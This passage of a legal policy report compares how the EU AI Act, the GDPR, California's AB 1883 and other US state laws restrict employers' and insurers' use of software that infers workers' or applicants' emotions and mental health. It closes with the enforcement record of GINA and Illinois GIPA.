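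It is also unclear how the ban applies to products that infer emotions only as a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions. An employer that switches on this feature is plainly using software to infer emotions, but it is less clear whether the ban covers the vendor. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that a product may be covered when it goes on sale if it is merely capable of inferring emotions. Read literally, that could include any general-purpose assistant that can process speech, which the Commission probably did not intend.

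### What counts as an emotion

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The Act's preamble lists eleven examples, including sadness, anger, shame and satisfaction, and the European Commission does not treat the list as complete. A vendor cannot avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The Commission also applies the ban to software that measures employees' boredom, motivation or job satisfaction. The ban therefore covers labels like "irritable" and "disengaged", for which the ADA offers little protection, if the software derives them from biometric data such as a face or voice.

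Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions. An employer may use a camera to detect that a lorry driver is falling asleep, and could probably use a headband like SmartCap's if it measured only fatigue. Obvious expressions are not emotions either. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but a shop may not use software to infer from a cashier's frown that the cashier is unhappy. A shop could therefore count its cashiers' smiles and discipline those who smiled too little, without inferring how anyone felt.

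The Commission states that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but also that software intended to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. An employer could argue that depression is a sickness, so detecting it is not emotion recognition. The Commission's specific statement about depression better indicates its view, but a court might find the two statements hard to reconcile. If the employer won, the ban would cover software that labels a worker "sad" but not software that labels a worker "moderately depressed". The label would matter as much under a mental-state version of GINA, but in the opposite direction.

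It is also unclear whether the ban covers moods, since neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish them from emotions, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. The preamble gives some support for including moods, because it describes the banned systems as detecting people's "emotional state".

It is less clear that the ban covers intentions. Legislators mentioned them in the definition of emotion recognition but not in the ban itself. The Future of Privacy Forum imagines software that analyses an employee's face during video calls and detects that they intend to resign. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering intentions, and the Commission sometimes refers to "emotions or intentions" when explaining it. But legislators may have left intentions out deliberately, as an employer facing a fine would argue.

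### Voices, keystrokes and written words

The most important limit on the ban is that, according to the European Commission, it covers only inferences from biometric data. The article does not state this limit, but the Commission applies it to keep the ban consistent with the definition in Article 3(39) and the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Written text is not biometric data, so the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from it, such as a chatbot that reads a cover letter and reports that the writer is anxious, even though the article's wording would seem to include it.

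On this reading, an employer may use what workers type, but not how they type, to infer that they are angry. Tone alerts on staff emails, like those Teramind sells, would be lawful under this article.

The ban is harder to apply to speech because speech contains both sound and words. The depression software that Karlin and colleagues tested combined a model of the caller's voice with a model of the transcript. An employer could argue that it may keep the transcript model if it drops the voice model. The Commission's guidelines on the ban do not discuss transcripts.

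The preamble supports the Commission's reading that the ban excludes text, because it refers to biometric data when it explains why emotion inference can be discriminatory and intrusive. A ban that included text might also stop a company from giving its staff a writing assistant that warns them when a draft email sounds angry. But legislators had already defined "emotion recognition system" and chose not to use the term in the ban. They did write "based on their biometric data" in the next item on the list, which bans software that infers traits such as race or sexual orientation. They also justified the emotion ban partly by the imbalance of power at work, which is the same whether the employer analyses a voice or an email. The Commission probably has the stronger case because of the preamble, but an employer that relies on the text exclusion is taking a risk.

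The meaning of "biometric data" is also disputed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission follows the Act's definition. But the Act's preamble says the definition should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's. Software can usually classify a face as angry without identifying the person. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban if the Court of Justice added the GDPR's condition.

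The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, again links emotion recognition to biometric data and excludes fatigue. The Act lets EU countries adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a national parliament could ban employers from inferring workers' emotions from text without waiting for a court or the Commission.

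### Applicants, staff and customers

The article does not mention recruitment, but the European Commission interprets the ban as covering it because job candidates face the same imbalance of power as employees. The preamble supports this by referring to situations "related to" the workplace. On this reading, an employer may not use software to score a candidate's emotions in a recorded video interview. The Commission also applies the ban to people on probation, contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people, wherever they work.

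A call centre may use software to detect that a customer is angry, for example to help staff respond, but not to track the emotions of its staff. Both voices are on the same recording, so compliance depends on separating them, which the software in the study by Karlin and colleagues sometimes failed to do. The Commission accepts that some systems aimed at other people will occasionally pick up workers, as when a camera looking for aggressive football fans also films the stewards. It treats these systems as outside the ban but holds the companies that use them responsible for ensuring that workers do not suffer as a result.

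The Commission also allows a call centre to analyse staff emotions only for personal training, provided that the results do not reach human resources and do not affect the working relationship. The article itself contains no such exception. The systems that MetLife and Humana reportedly used in the United States would not meet the Commission's conditions, because supervisors received reports on individual workers.

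The ban applies even when an employer's purpose is benign. The Commission considers software unlawful if it monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even to prevent conflict. It does not object to software that measures the general noise and mood level of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions. Averaging the emotion scores of ten team members would not qualify, because the software would first have to infer each person's emotions.

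### Stress, burnout and dangerous machines

The exception for medical and safety reasons could make the ban ineffective if read broadly, because almost any employer that monitors stress can claim to be protecting its workers' health. The European Commission therefore interprets it narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a device with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress or wellbeing does not qualify, nor does software for detecting burnout or depression among staff. An employer may, however, provide a tool that helps an autistic employee recognise colleagues' emotions.

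Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure workers' anxiety or boredom if those states create a specific danger, for instance when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer must consider less intrusive alternatives and limit who it monitors and for how long. It may not use the data for anything else, such as assessing performance. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion before monitoring begins.

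The EU ban is much stricter than GINA's exception for wellness programmes. It has no exception for consent or averaged data, so an employer could not make a mood-tracking wellness app lawful by asking staff to sign a form.

### Why insurers escape

The ban covers only work and education, so it binds insurers as employers but not when they score customers. Many respondents to a 2025 European Commission consultation wanted a broader ban, and several of them pointed to sensitive areas such as migration. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission saw no immediate need to change the article. It argued that there was no evidence that the Act's rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people's rights, although most of those rules had not yet started to apply.

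The Act permits high-risk AI systems, but their developers must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable training data, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. One reason an insurer could face these rules is that emotion recognition outside work and education is high-risk. For this purpose the definition does include intentions, so it should cover software that analyses a claimant's voice for signs of an intention to deceive. The European Commission's 2026 draft also includes a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the results.

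Second, an AI system is high-risk if an insurer uses it to assess individuals' risk or set prices for life or health insurance. This rule applies whether or not the system uses biometric data, so it would cover an underwriting system that scored an applicant's voice, emails or phone use. An insurer could not avoid the rule by using one program to produce the mood score and another to set the price, because the Commission would treat programs that work together this way as a single system.

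It is less certain whether disability insurance counts as health insurance. Some respondents to the consultation complained that the Act did not mention it. The Commission's draft counts accident and sickness insurance as health insurance, which would probably include many disability policies. But the draft's reason is that accident and sickness policies usually pay for medical treatment, whereas disability insurance replaces lost income.

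The insurance rule also leaves out claims management. An insurer could have software read a claimant's emails to support an argument that the claimant's back pain is really depression, and that system would fall under neither high-risk rule. If the software analysed the claimant's voice instead, it could count as emotion recognition.

The high-risk rules address what Horiuchi calls the error pathway better than the success pathway. They should make it harder to sell a score that does not measure what the vendor claims, but they do not stop an insurer from charging more because of an accurate score.

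These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment left Article 5(1)(f) unchanged.

The high-risk rules will not apply to a system put on the market before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a voice-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling that system to insurers for years without meeting the new requirements. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch such products before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even if a redesign would make them more accurate.

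Another prohibition may cover some insurers sooner. Article 5(1)(c) bans "social scoring", which includes evaluating people over time by their inferred personality and then treating them worse in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from. An insurer that raised a premium because of a score from a job interview would be using data from an unrelated setting, but it could argue that one interview is not an evaluation "over a certain period of time". The case for applying the ban would be stronger against an insurer that relied on ten years of social media posts.

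### What people must be told now

Article 50(3) of the Act already requires any company that uses an emotion recognition system, including an insurer, to inform the people exposed to it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone this duty. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has since published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties.

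Article 50 requires an insurer that analyses emotion in a recorded telephone interview to tell the applicant. It does not require the insurer to let the applicant refuse, and the duty to tell applicants does not cover emotion inferred from text. Chatbot developers must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, so someone who types answers to an insurer's chatbot should learn that it is a machine. But Article 50 does not require the insurer to say that the chatbot is inferring their mood from the answers.

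Once the high-risk rules apply, insurers and employers that use high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people will have to inform those people. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. That right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right is probably of little use before then.

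### What data protection law adds

The GDPR applies to personal data from any source, so it is the main protection for people when software scores them based on text. Article 9 forbids companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies, and the GDPR's preamble extends this to future health. Article 9 therefore covers both a score for present depression, which GINA would leave to other laws, and a prediction of future depression, which the ADA may not cover.

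The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it held that the article covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that Article 9's ban applies whether or not the information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for medicines as health data even though customers might be ordering for someone else. A depression score should therefore count as health data even if four out of five people with that score are not depressed. But an ordinary cover letter presumably does not become health data just because a model could look for depression in it.

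The exceptions matter more to insurers than to employers. A company may process health data with a person's explicit consent, but that consent must be freely given. European data protection authorities doubt that job applicants can freely refuse an employer. Insurers can more plausibly rely on consent, although an applicant who refuses may not get a policy. National law can further limit the use of health data.

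The label "emotionally unstable" may not count as health data if it describes a temperament. The company would then need only an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the applicant's interests. Hungary's data protection authority treated the results of Budapest Bank's emotion analysis as ordinary personal data but still found that the bank had broken the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as rejecting a job applicant (an example from the preamble). A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves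 a substantial public interest.

Article 22 can apply to a vendor even when its customer makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning should apply to a vendor whose score largely determines whom an employer rejects. The article would not apply if a recruiter genuinely weighed the score against other evidence, even if the score influenced the outcome.

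The GDPR also gives people access to the personal data that a company holds about them. Someone who suspects that an employer or insurer scored them can ask to see the score. This helps because applicants seldom know what to sue over.

A company may need sensitive data to find out whether its model uses proxies for depression. The 2026 amendment also added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets companies process such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would be enough and they delete it afterwards. They may not give other parties access to the data, which protects people's privacy but makes it harder for an independent auditor to hold it.

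### The applicant, scored from voice and from text

Suppose the applicant whom a vendor's software scored as "emotionally unstable" had applied to an employer and a disability insurer in the EU, and the software analysed only the sound of the recorded interview answers. The Commission counts recruitment as work, and a voice provides biometric data. The employer's best defence would be that instability is a temperament, not an emotion. The applicant could reply that the software had only one recording, so it must have inferred how the applicant felt that day and treated this as evidence of a lasting trait. The Commission's broad interpretation favours the applicant, but its guidelines on the ban give no example about personality. If the applicant is right, both the employer and the vendor have broken the law, even if the score was accurate.

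If the software analysed only the cover letter and old online posts and produced the same score, the ban would not apply on the European Commission's reading, and the employer could use the score if it complied with the GDPR. AI systems for recruitment are high-risk, so the employer and vendor will face more requirements from December 2027. The Commission's draft allows exemptions for systems that do only minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people, as this one does.

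| Who scores the applicant | From voice | From text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer, now | Banned if instability counts as an emotion; GDPR | GDPR |
| Employer, from December 2027 | Same ban; high-risk rules if the ban does not apply | High-risk rules for recruitment; GDPR |
| Insurer, now | Duty to inform if instability counts as an emotion; GDPR | GDPR |
| Insurer, from December 2027 | High-risk rules for insurance, and for emotion recognition if it applies; GDPR | High-risk rules for insurance; GDPR |

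The table is based on the assumptions that the disability policy counts as health insurance, that no exemption for older systems applies and that the insurer runs the software itself. If the insurer buys a finished score from the vendor, it could argue that only the vendor used an emotion recognition system and should have informed the applicant. The vendor might have told the applicant about the job interview but not about the insurer. The GDPR would still require the insurer to tell the applicant, usually within a month, that it had obtained the data and where they came from.

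## US state laws on emotional states, neural data and inferred health data

California has come closest of any US state to copying the EU ban. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect data from employees' nervous systems. The law sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026).

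On the same day, Newsom signed the bill that stops life and disability insurers from using genetic information. Neither law stops those insurers from scoring an applicant's mood.

### Emails as well as faces

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a ban on predicting workers' emotions from "their biometric data". When legislators introduced the bill in February, it was limited to AI that analysed a worker's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, tone of voice or heart rate. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which collects every version of the bill, shows that legislators deleted that limit in April.

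The final text covers any AI tool that collects employees' "communications", which it lists separately from "biometrics". An employer that uses AI software to flag angry emails from staff would therefore probably break California law, although the European Commission would allow it. A court would start with the wording that legislators passed. The employer could point out that in August the bill's author still described emotion recognition as using biometric data, but the author was giving an example of a tool that the bill would cover.

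The word "collects" leaves a wider gap. Suppose a manager pastes six months of an employee's emails into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether the employee is unhappy. The employer could argue that its mail server collected the emails and the chatbot only analyzed them, so it is not a surveillance tool. The employee could reply that the server and the chatbot together form one "system", a word in the statute's definition. Legislators could have avoided this dispute by banning the inference, whichever tool collected the data.

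AB 1883 also does not prohibit employers from buying a finished score or acting on one, and it does not bind the vendor. A companion law, SB 947, restricts some uses of scores from July 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a human must corroborate the output. An employer that gave a purchased stress score and a manager's report equal weight might not trigger either rule.

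### Employees but not applicants

The law protects an "employee", defined as a person whom an employer employs, and "employ" includes permitting someone to work. Someone on a trial shift might qualify, but a person who has only recorded answers to interview questions does not appear to. In late August, legislators removed a reference to control over "access to work or job opportunities" from the bill's definition of an employer. That wording would have given applicants an argument that the law covered them.

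AB 1883 therefore does little to protect the applicant whom a vendor's software scored as "emotionally unstable". An employer could score the emotions of everyone it interviews and keep the results of those it hires, as long as it stopped using the software on them once they started work. The European Commission interprets the EU ban as covering job applicants too.

AB 1883 covers state and local government and, unlike GINA and the ADA, has no minimum number of employees. It does not cover independent contractors. Legislators removed them in August after business groups objected that contractors differ from employees and work under their own contracts.

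### Moods, disorders and temperaments

Legislators did not define "emotional state", and staff of the Assembly's appropriations committee seem to have read the term broadly. Their May analysis, California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), gives the example of an employer who might face enforcement for using a security camera that can detect "unease".

Depression is harder to classify. Earlier versions of the bill would have separately banned employers from using surveillance tools to infer any trait that California's employment discrimination law protects, including mental disability, but legislators deleted that ban in July. An employer could argue that a depression score concerns a disability, and that legislators chose not to ban such inferences. An employee could answer that low mood is a central symptom of depression, so software can hardly infer the disorder without inferring an emotional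 state. The employee probably has the better argument, but the bill could have settled the question by defining "emotional state".

The law also bans predictions, and calling someone "emotionally unstable" amounts to predicting that their emotions will swing. The ban could therefore apply even if an employer argued that such a lasting tendency is not a state.

The vendor of the call-centre software that MetLife and Humana reportedly used could say that the software measures how cheerful a worker sounds, not how the worker feels. But the bill's author named this software as an example of what the bill would regulate, which would help an employee in court.

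The final text also focuses more on how an employer uses a tool than on what the tool can do. For several weeks in July and August, the bill would have banned AI surveillance tools "capable of" inferring emotions, which could have covered any meeting software with an emotion feature, even if nobody switched it on. The law bans using a tool on employees "for" that purpose. This spares ordinary software, but an employer might claim that it bought a tool for quality control and that the emotion scores were incidental.

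### An unclear exception for safety

AB 1883 allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The final condition might apply to every use or only to uses other than safety. Barnes & Thornburg reads it as applying to every use, which would make a safety tool unlawful if it inferred emotions. HR Dive summarises the law as permitting surveillance tools to ensure safety, without mentioning the condition.

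The difference matters for SmartCap, the headband that monitors miners' fatigue, because it collects neural data. If it uses AI, a California mine could give it to employees only if there really is an exception for safety. The EU ban does not raise this problem, because it does not concern neural data as such.

The bill's history supports both readings. From April to July, the clause plainly excluded safety tools that used AI to make inferences from emotions or neural data. Legislators then removed that proviso, and the official summary of the July version described safety as an exemption. In August they took safety out of that part of the summary but did not change the clause. The strict reading still fits the whole law better, because an employer could present almost any stress monitoring as a safety measure, so a mine that relied on the looser reading would be taking a risk.

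A separate exemption covers aircraft development and work on national security, military, space or defence products. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or contract.

### How the bill narrowed

| Date in 2026 | Main contents or changes |
| --- | --- |
| 12 February | Bans tools with emotion or gait recognition, most face recognition and neural data collection; bans inferring disability and other protected traits; lets workers sue |
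| 13 April | Removes the biometric limit on emotion inference; adds a safety clause |
| 18 May | Limits face recognition only when employers use it to make inferences for dismissal or discipline |
| 2 July | Drops the limits on gait, face recognition and protected traits; covers only tools that use AI; loosens the safety clause |
| 13 August | Removes workers' right to sue; drops independent contractors |
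| 21 August | Replaces "workers" with "employees"; replaces "capable of" with "for"; lets the state's Labor Commissioner enforce the law instead of requiring it |

Most changes narrowed the bill, but the April amendments extended its ban on inferring emotions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as a move towards "largely technology neutral language". Legislators replaced a list of banned technologies with a list of banned inferences. When they later shortened that list, they kept the ban on inferring emotions, without its biometric limit.

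### The arguments in Sacramento

The labor unions that sponsored the bill argued that emotion software is intrusive and unreliable. They warned that it may misread cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive". Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that how people feel on a given day is part of "what privacy is made of", an objection that applies even if the software is accurate.

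Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, spot unsafe driving, or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They accepted that limits on using such tools against workers might be justified, but opposed a blanket ban. In effect, they preferred a use ban to an acquisition ban. A use ban would preserve the safety benefits but make violations harder to prove.

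Some of these tools would probably remain lawful. Software can detect shouting from its volume without inferring that anyone is angry, and a camera can record that a driver has closed their eyes. The bill would affect software that predicts from an employee's agitation that they are about to become violent. The County of Fresno warned that the bill could make it harder to respond to threats of workplace violence, and this objection has some force for such software.

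Associations of public employers also argued that the definition of a surveillance tool was broad enough to include key fobs, security cameras and messaging services such as Slack. The definition is that broad, but employers break the law only if they use such a tool with AI to infer emotions or collect neural data.

### A leftover clause on penalties

Until August, the bill would have let workers or their unions sue for damages. Its author removed that right in the Senate's appropriations committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. That leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner, whose office mainly handles wage disputes, and to public prosecutors. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation.

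One clause still provides that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" may recover a penalty. The California Farm Bureau told members in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill gave employees a right to sue. However, the clause dates from the February version, which did give employees that right, and legislators probably forgot to change it. A court would be reluctant to restore a right that legislators had deliberately deleted.

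Employees may also be able to enforce AB 1883 through California's Private Attorneys General Act. Senate committee staff noted that the Act lets employees sue for civil penalties for Labor Code violations on behalf of themselves, other employees and the state. AB 1883 belongs to the Labor Code and creates a civil penalty. Employers would argue that legislators meant to leave enforcement to officials, and no court has yet had reason to decide the question.

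### Neural data and the same conclusion from text

AB 1883's ban on emotion inference depends on what the software infers. Its ban on neural data depends instead on the data's source, so an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool to collect neural data even if the tool never infers an emotion from them.

California and Colorado had already added neural data to their general consumer privacy laws in 2024. California defines neural data as information obtained by measuring activity in the brain or nerves, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. AB 1883 uses the same definition. These rules would therefore protect the wearable device's readings in Horiuchi's example, but not the old online posts.

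The definition is also unclear because it includes nerves outside the brain, some of which control sweating. An employee could argue that a wristband that measures sweat to detect stress collects neural data. The manufacturer would reply that the device measures skin, not nerves. A rule about conclusions on a person's mental or emotional state would cover the wristband, the headband and the emails.

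Colorado's law is even narrower, protecting neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone. A company can measure stress with a headband without doing that. The state's privacy act also excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. Colorado's privacy regulations treat inferences about a mental health condition as sensitive, whatever data they came from, but the same exclusion applies.

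Under California's consumer privacy law, employees and applicants could ask a large private employer for the inferences it has drawn about them, including the score. AB 1883 gives applicants no such right. The privacy law once exempted information about workers, but that exemption has expired, as Oakland Privacy explained to the Assembly committee. The law's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends" and "predispositions", and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see inferences that a business generated itself. But the law does not cover small companies or public employers, does not forbid the employer to produce the score, and exempts much of the information that insurers hold under federal financial privacy law.

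### Inferred health data in Washington State

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closer to a source-neutral rule. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm. A depression score would count whether it came from a voice recording, a shopping history or old posts. The label "emotionally unstable" might not count if it describes temperament rather than mental health.

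A company needs a person's consent to collect such data unless the data is needed to provide something the person has asked for. To sell the data, it needs a separate signed authorisation, and it may not refuse service to someone who will not sign. Consumers can sue companies that break these rules.

These rules mostly do not apply to insurers and employers, though they would greatly restrict the applicant's vendor if they did. The act excludes people acting in an employment context, so an employer could score its staff without their consent. It also exempts information that companies handle under the federal financial privacy law or the state insurance commissioner's privacy rules, which cover much of what an insurer does with an application.

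These exemptions do not clearly cover the vendor's sale to the disability insurer. If the vendor produced the score from interview answers, it could claim that the applicant was acting in an employment context. That claim is weaker if the score came from the applicant's old posts, and weaker still once the vendor offers the score to an insurer. If the act applies, the vendor needs the applicant's signature before selling the score. Washington's act might therefore stop a sale that a law modelled on GINA would allow, but it would do little to stop the insurer from producing the same score itself.

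### Other states and a possible federal override

California's unions hope other states will copy the new employment laws. In a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the president of the Massachusetts Labor Federation called on Massachusetts to act next. A California bill to make employers tell workers when they use AI tools stalled in committee, so employees may not know they have anything to report to the Labor Commissioner. Annette Bernhardt, an adviser at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called the new laws a breakthrough but said there was "much more to be done" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

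Congress could override all of these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for legislation to replace them with a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so AB 1883 remains valid unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The voluntary "self-policing" accord that Trump announced the day before Newsom signed the bill does not override it either.

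State insurance laws are better protected from federal preemption than state employment laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. If Congress passed a general law blocking state AI rules, that law could preempt AB 1883, while a state ban on mental-state scores in underwriting might survive.

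## What enforcement has achieved

California's ban on inferring employees' emotions does not take effect until January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. GINA's employment rules have applied since November 2009, and Illinois has had a genetic privacy law since 1998. The enforcement records of these two laws show which violations people complain about, how often the complainants win and what employers pay.

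### GINA in court, 2009 to 2018

Areheart and Roberts searched two legal databases for federal decisions on GINA claims from November 2009 to June 2018 and found 184. In about 60 per cent of them, the worker alleged no facts that could support the claim. Typically, the worker in these cases had complained to the EEOC of race or sex discrimination and then sued under every federal anti-discrimination law. The remaining decisions came from 48 disputes in which the GINA claim was at least plausible.

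No worker proved discrimination because of a genetic test result. In the closest case, an employer dismissed a woman the day after her genetic test, before the result was available. Most of the successful claims were about requests for information, usually about family medical history. In five of the 48 disputes, the employer had taken no obvious action against the worker. Workers therefore won mostly under GINA's ban on acquiring genetic information, although Congress had passed the Act mainly to stop employers from acting on test results.

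Discrimination claims often failed because workers could not show that the decision-maker knew about their genes or family history. In one case, nobody disputed that the manager had been unaware of the plaintiff's sickle cell. Of the 48 plaintiffs, 26 had lost their jobs and few were rejected applicants. Applicants have only brief contact with an employer and seldom learn why it turned them down.

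The largest award came in the Atlas Logistics case, where the company took cheek swabs from warehouse workers to identify a culprit. In 2015 a jury awarded the two workers who sued $2.2 million, even though the company had not punished them. They could not collect most of it because federal law caps the combined punitive and distress damages under GINA at $300,000 per worker for the largest employers and $50,000 for the smallest that the Act covers. The same caps apply under the ADA, where they can reduce an award even more. The EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* describes a case in which a jury awarded $36 million in punitive damages against a trucking company for refusing to hire a deaf driver, and the court then cut the damages to fit the caps.

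The study cannot show how often employers broke the law. It covers only disputes that reached a federal judge and produced a decision in the databases, and most disputes end earlier. An employer that dismissed someone over a genetic test and then settled privately would not appear in it.

### Federal complaints and lawsuits

A worker must file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC before suing under GINA. The agency can dismiss the charge, help the parties to settle or sue the employer itself. The EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) covers private employers and state and local governments:

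| Fiscal year | Charges with a GINA claim | Share of all charges | Charges closed | Closed with merit | Money recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 238 | 0.26% | 248 | 15% | $0.8 million |
| 2017 | 206 | 0.24% | 267 | 21% | $0.7 million |
| 2018 | 220 | 0.29% | 288 | 16% | $0.4 million |
| 2019 | 209 | 0.29% | 284 | 13% | $0.4 million |
| 2020 | 440 | 0.65% | 263 | 31% | $0.5 million |

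"With merit" means that the worker received something or that the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe the employer had broken the law. In 2020, about 81 charges closed this way, for an average of roughly $6,000 each. Many of these charges also included claims under other laws, so GINA may not account for all of the money.

The number of charges doubled in 2020, possibly because of pandemic screening. Many employers began asking whether anyone in a worker's household was ill, and a relative's illness is genetic information under GINA. If screening was the cause, the increase fits the pattern in the courts, since workers can easily notice a question their employer asks every morning.

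The EEOC rarely sues under GINA. Of the 1,261 suits it filed from fiscal 2016 to 2025, eight included a GINA claim: two in 2016, three in 2017, one in 2023 and two in 2024. It resolved no GINA suits in fiscal 2025. One of the larger settlements came in October 2023, when the retailer Dollar General agreed to pay $1 million over medical examinations at an Alabama warehouse. The EEOC had accused it of asking new recruits about their relatives' illnesses and of withdrawing job offers because of the recruits' own conditions, which falls under the ADA.

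### The EEOC since 2025

The EEOC now has fewer staff and different priorities. *Annual Report on EEOC Developments* (Borgel, Brailey and colleagues, 2026), a review by an employers' law firm, reports that the agency's staff fell from 2,170 to 1,809 during fiscal 2025. For much of that year it had too few commissioners to approve large cases. It filed six suits over systemic discrimination, meaning a pattern or policy with a broad effect, down from 13 in fiscal 2024 and 25 in fiscal 2023.

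In 2023 the EEOC's stated priorities included examining how employers use AI in employment decisions. Its recent priorities are religious freedom, "sex-based rights" and discrimination against American workers in favour of foreign ones. The agency still enforces the law in general, and in fiscal 2025 it recovered $660 million for workers, its third-highest total. But a suit over software that scores moods would fit none of its recent priorities, and since January 2026 the commissioners have had to vote on nearly every new suit. In fiscal 2025 the general counsel authorised 84 of the 94 suits without a vote.

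The agency has also retreated from disparate impact claims. In September 2025 it told its offices to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, leaving workers to bring those claims themselves. GINA never allowed disparate impact claims, so the change doesn't affect genetic discrimination cases. It matters more for claims about software that rejects people with depression at a higher rate without labelling anyone depressed. Illinois is moving in the opposite direction. In *Several Changes Likely Coming to Illinois Employment Laws* (2026), FordHarrison expected the state to write disparate impact expressly into its employment law.

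The ADA featured in 35 of the EEOC's 94 suits in fiscal 2025, and three suits alleged a prohibited medical question or examination. The agency also supported David Meza, a railway worker whom Union Pacific had barred from some work for five years after a brain injury. The company argued that it was worried about future seizures and did not regard him as currently impaired. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that a jury could find that it did regard him as impaired, because its medical examiner had described changes the injury had already made to Meza's brain.

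That ruling slightly narrows the gap Hoffman identified for people whom an employer expects to become ill. If software predicts depression within two years because an applicant's speech has already slowed, the applicant could argue that the employer perceived an existing impairment. An employer that saw only the words "high future risk" could still deny perceiving one.

### Why health insurance cases are so hard to find

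All 184 decisions in the study by Areheart and Roberts concerned employment. Title I, GINA's health insurance part, amends existing laws and leaves enforcement to the agencies responsible for them, including the Departments of Labor, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services. Most of those laws do not let a customer sue. Someone who suspects that a health insurer used a genetic test can complain to an agency, but the complaint will not produce a court decision that researchers could find.

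Health insurers may also have little reason to break Title I, because the Affordable Care Act already stops many of them from charging people more for being ill. The lack of court cases is consistent with both full compliance and frequent violations.

### Illinois lets people sue for a fixed sum

The Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act (GIPA) protects much the same information as GINA, including family medical history. The main difference is enforcement. Under GIPA, anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. According to *Are Genetic Information and Privacy Act (GIPA) Lawsuits Against Life Insurers Fatally Flawed?* (2025), a person who wins receives $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if greater. The company may also have to pay the person's lawyers.

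Fixed damages make class actions worthwhile. If a company negligently asks 1,000 applicants about their parents' illnesses, it could owe $2.5 million, or $15 million if it acted recklessly, even if none of them answered the question or lost a job. An applicant suing alone would have little reason to hire a lawyer, and under GINA most would have no losses to claim.

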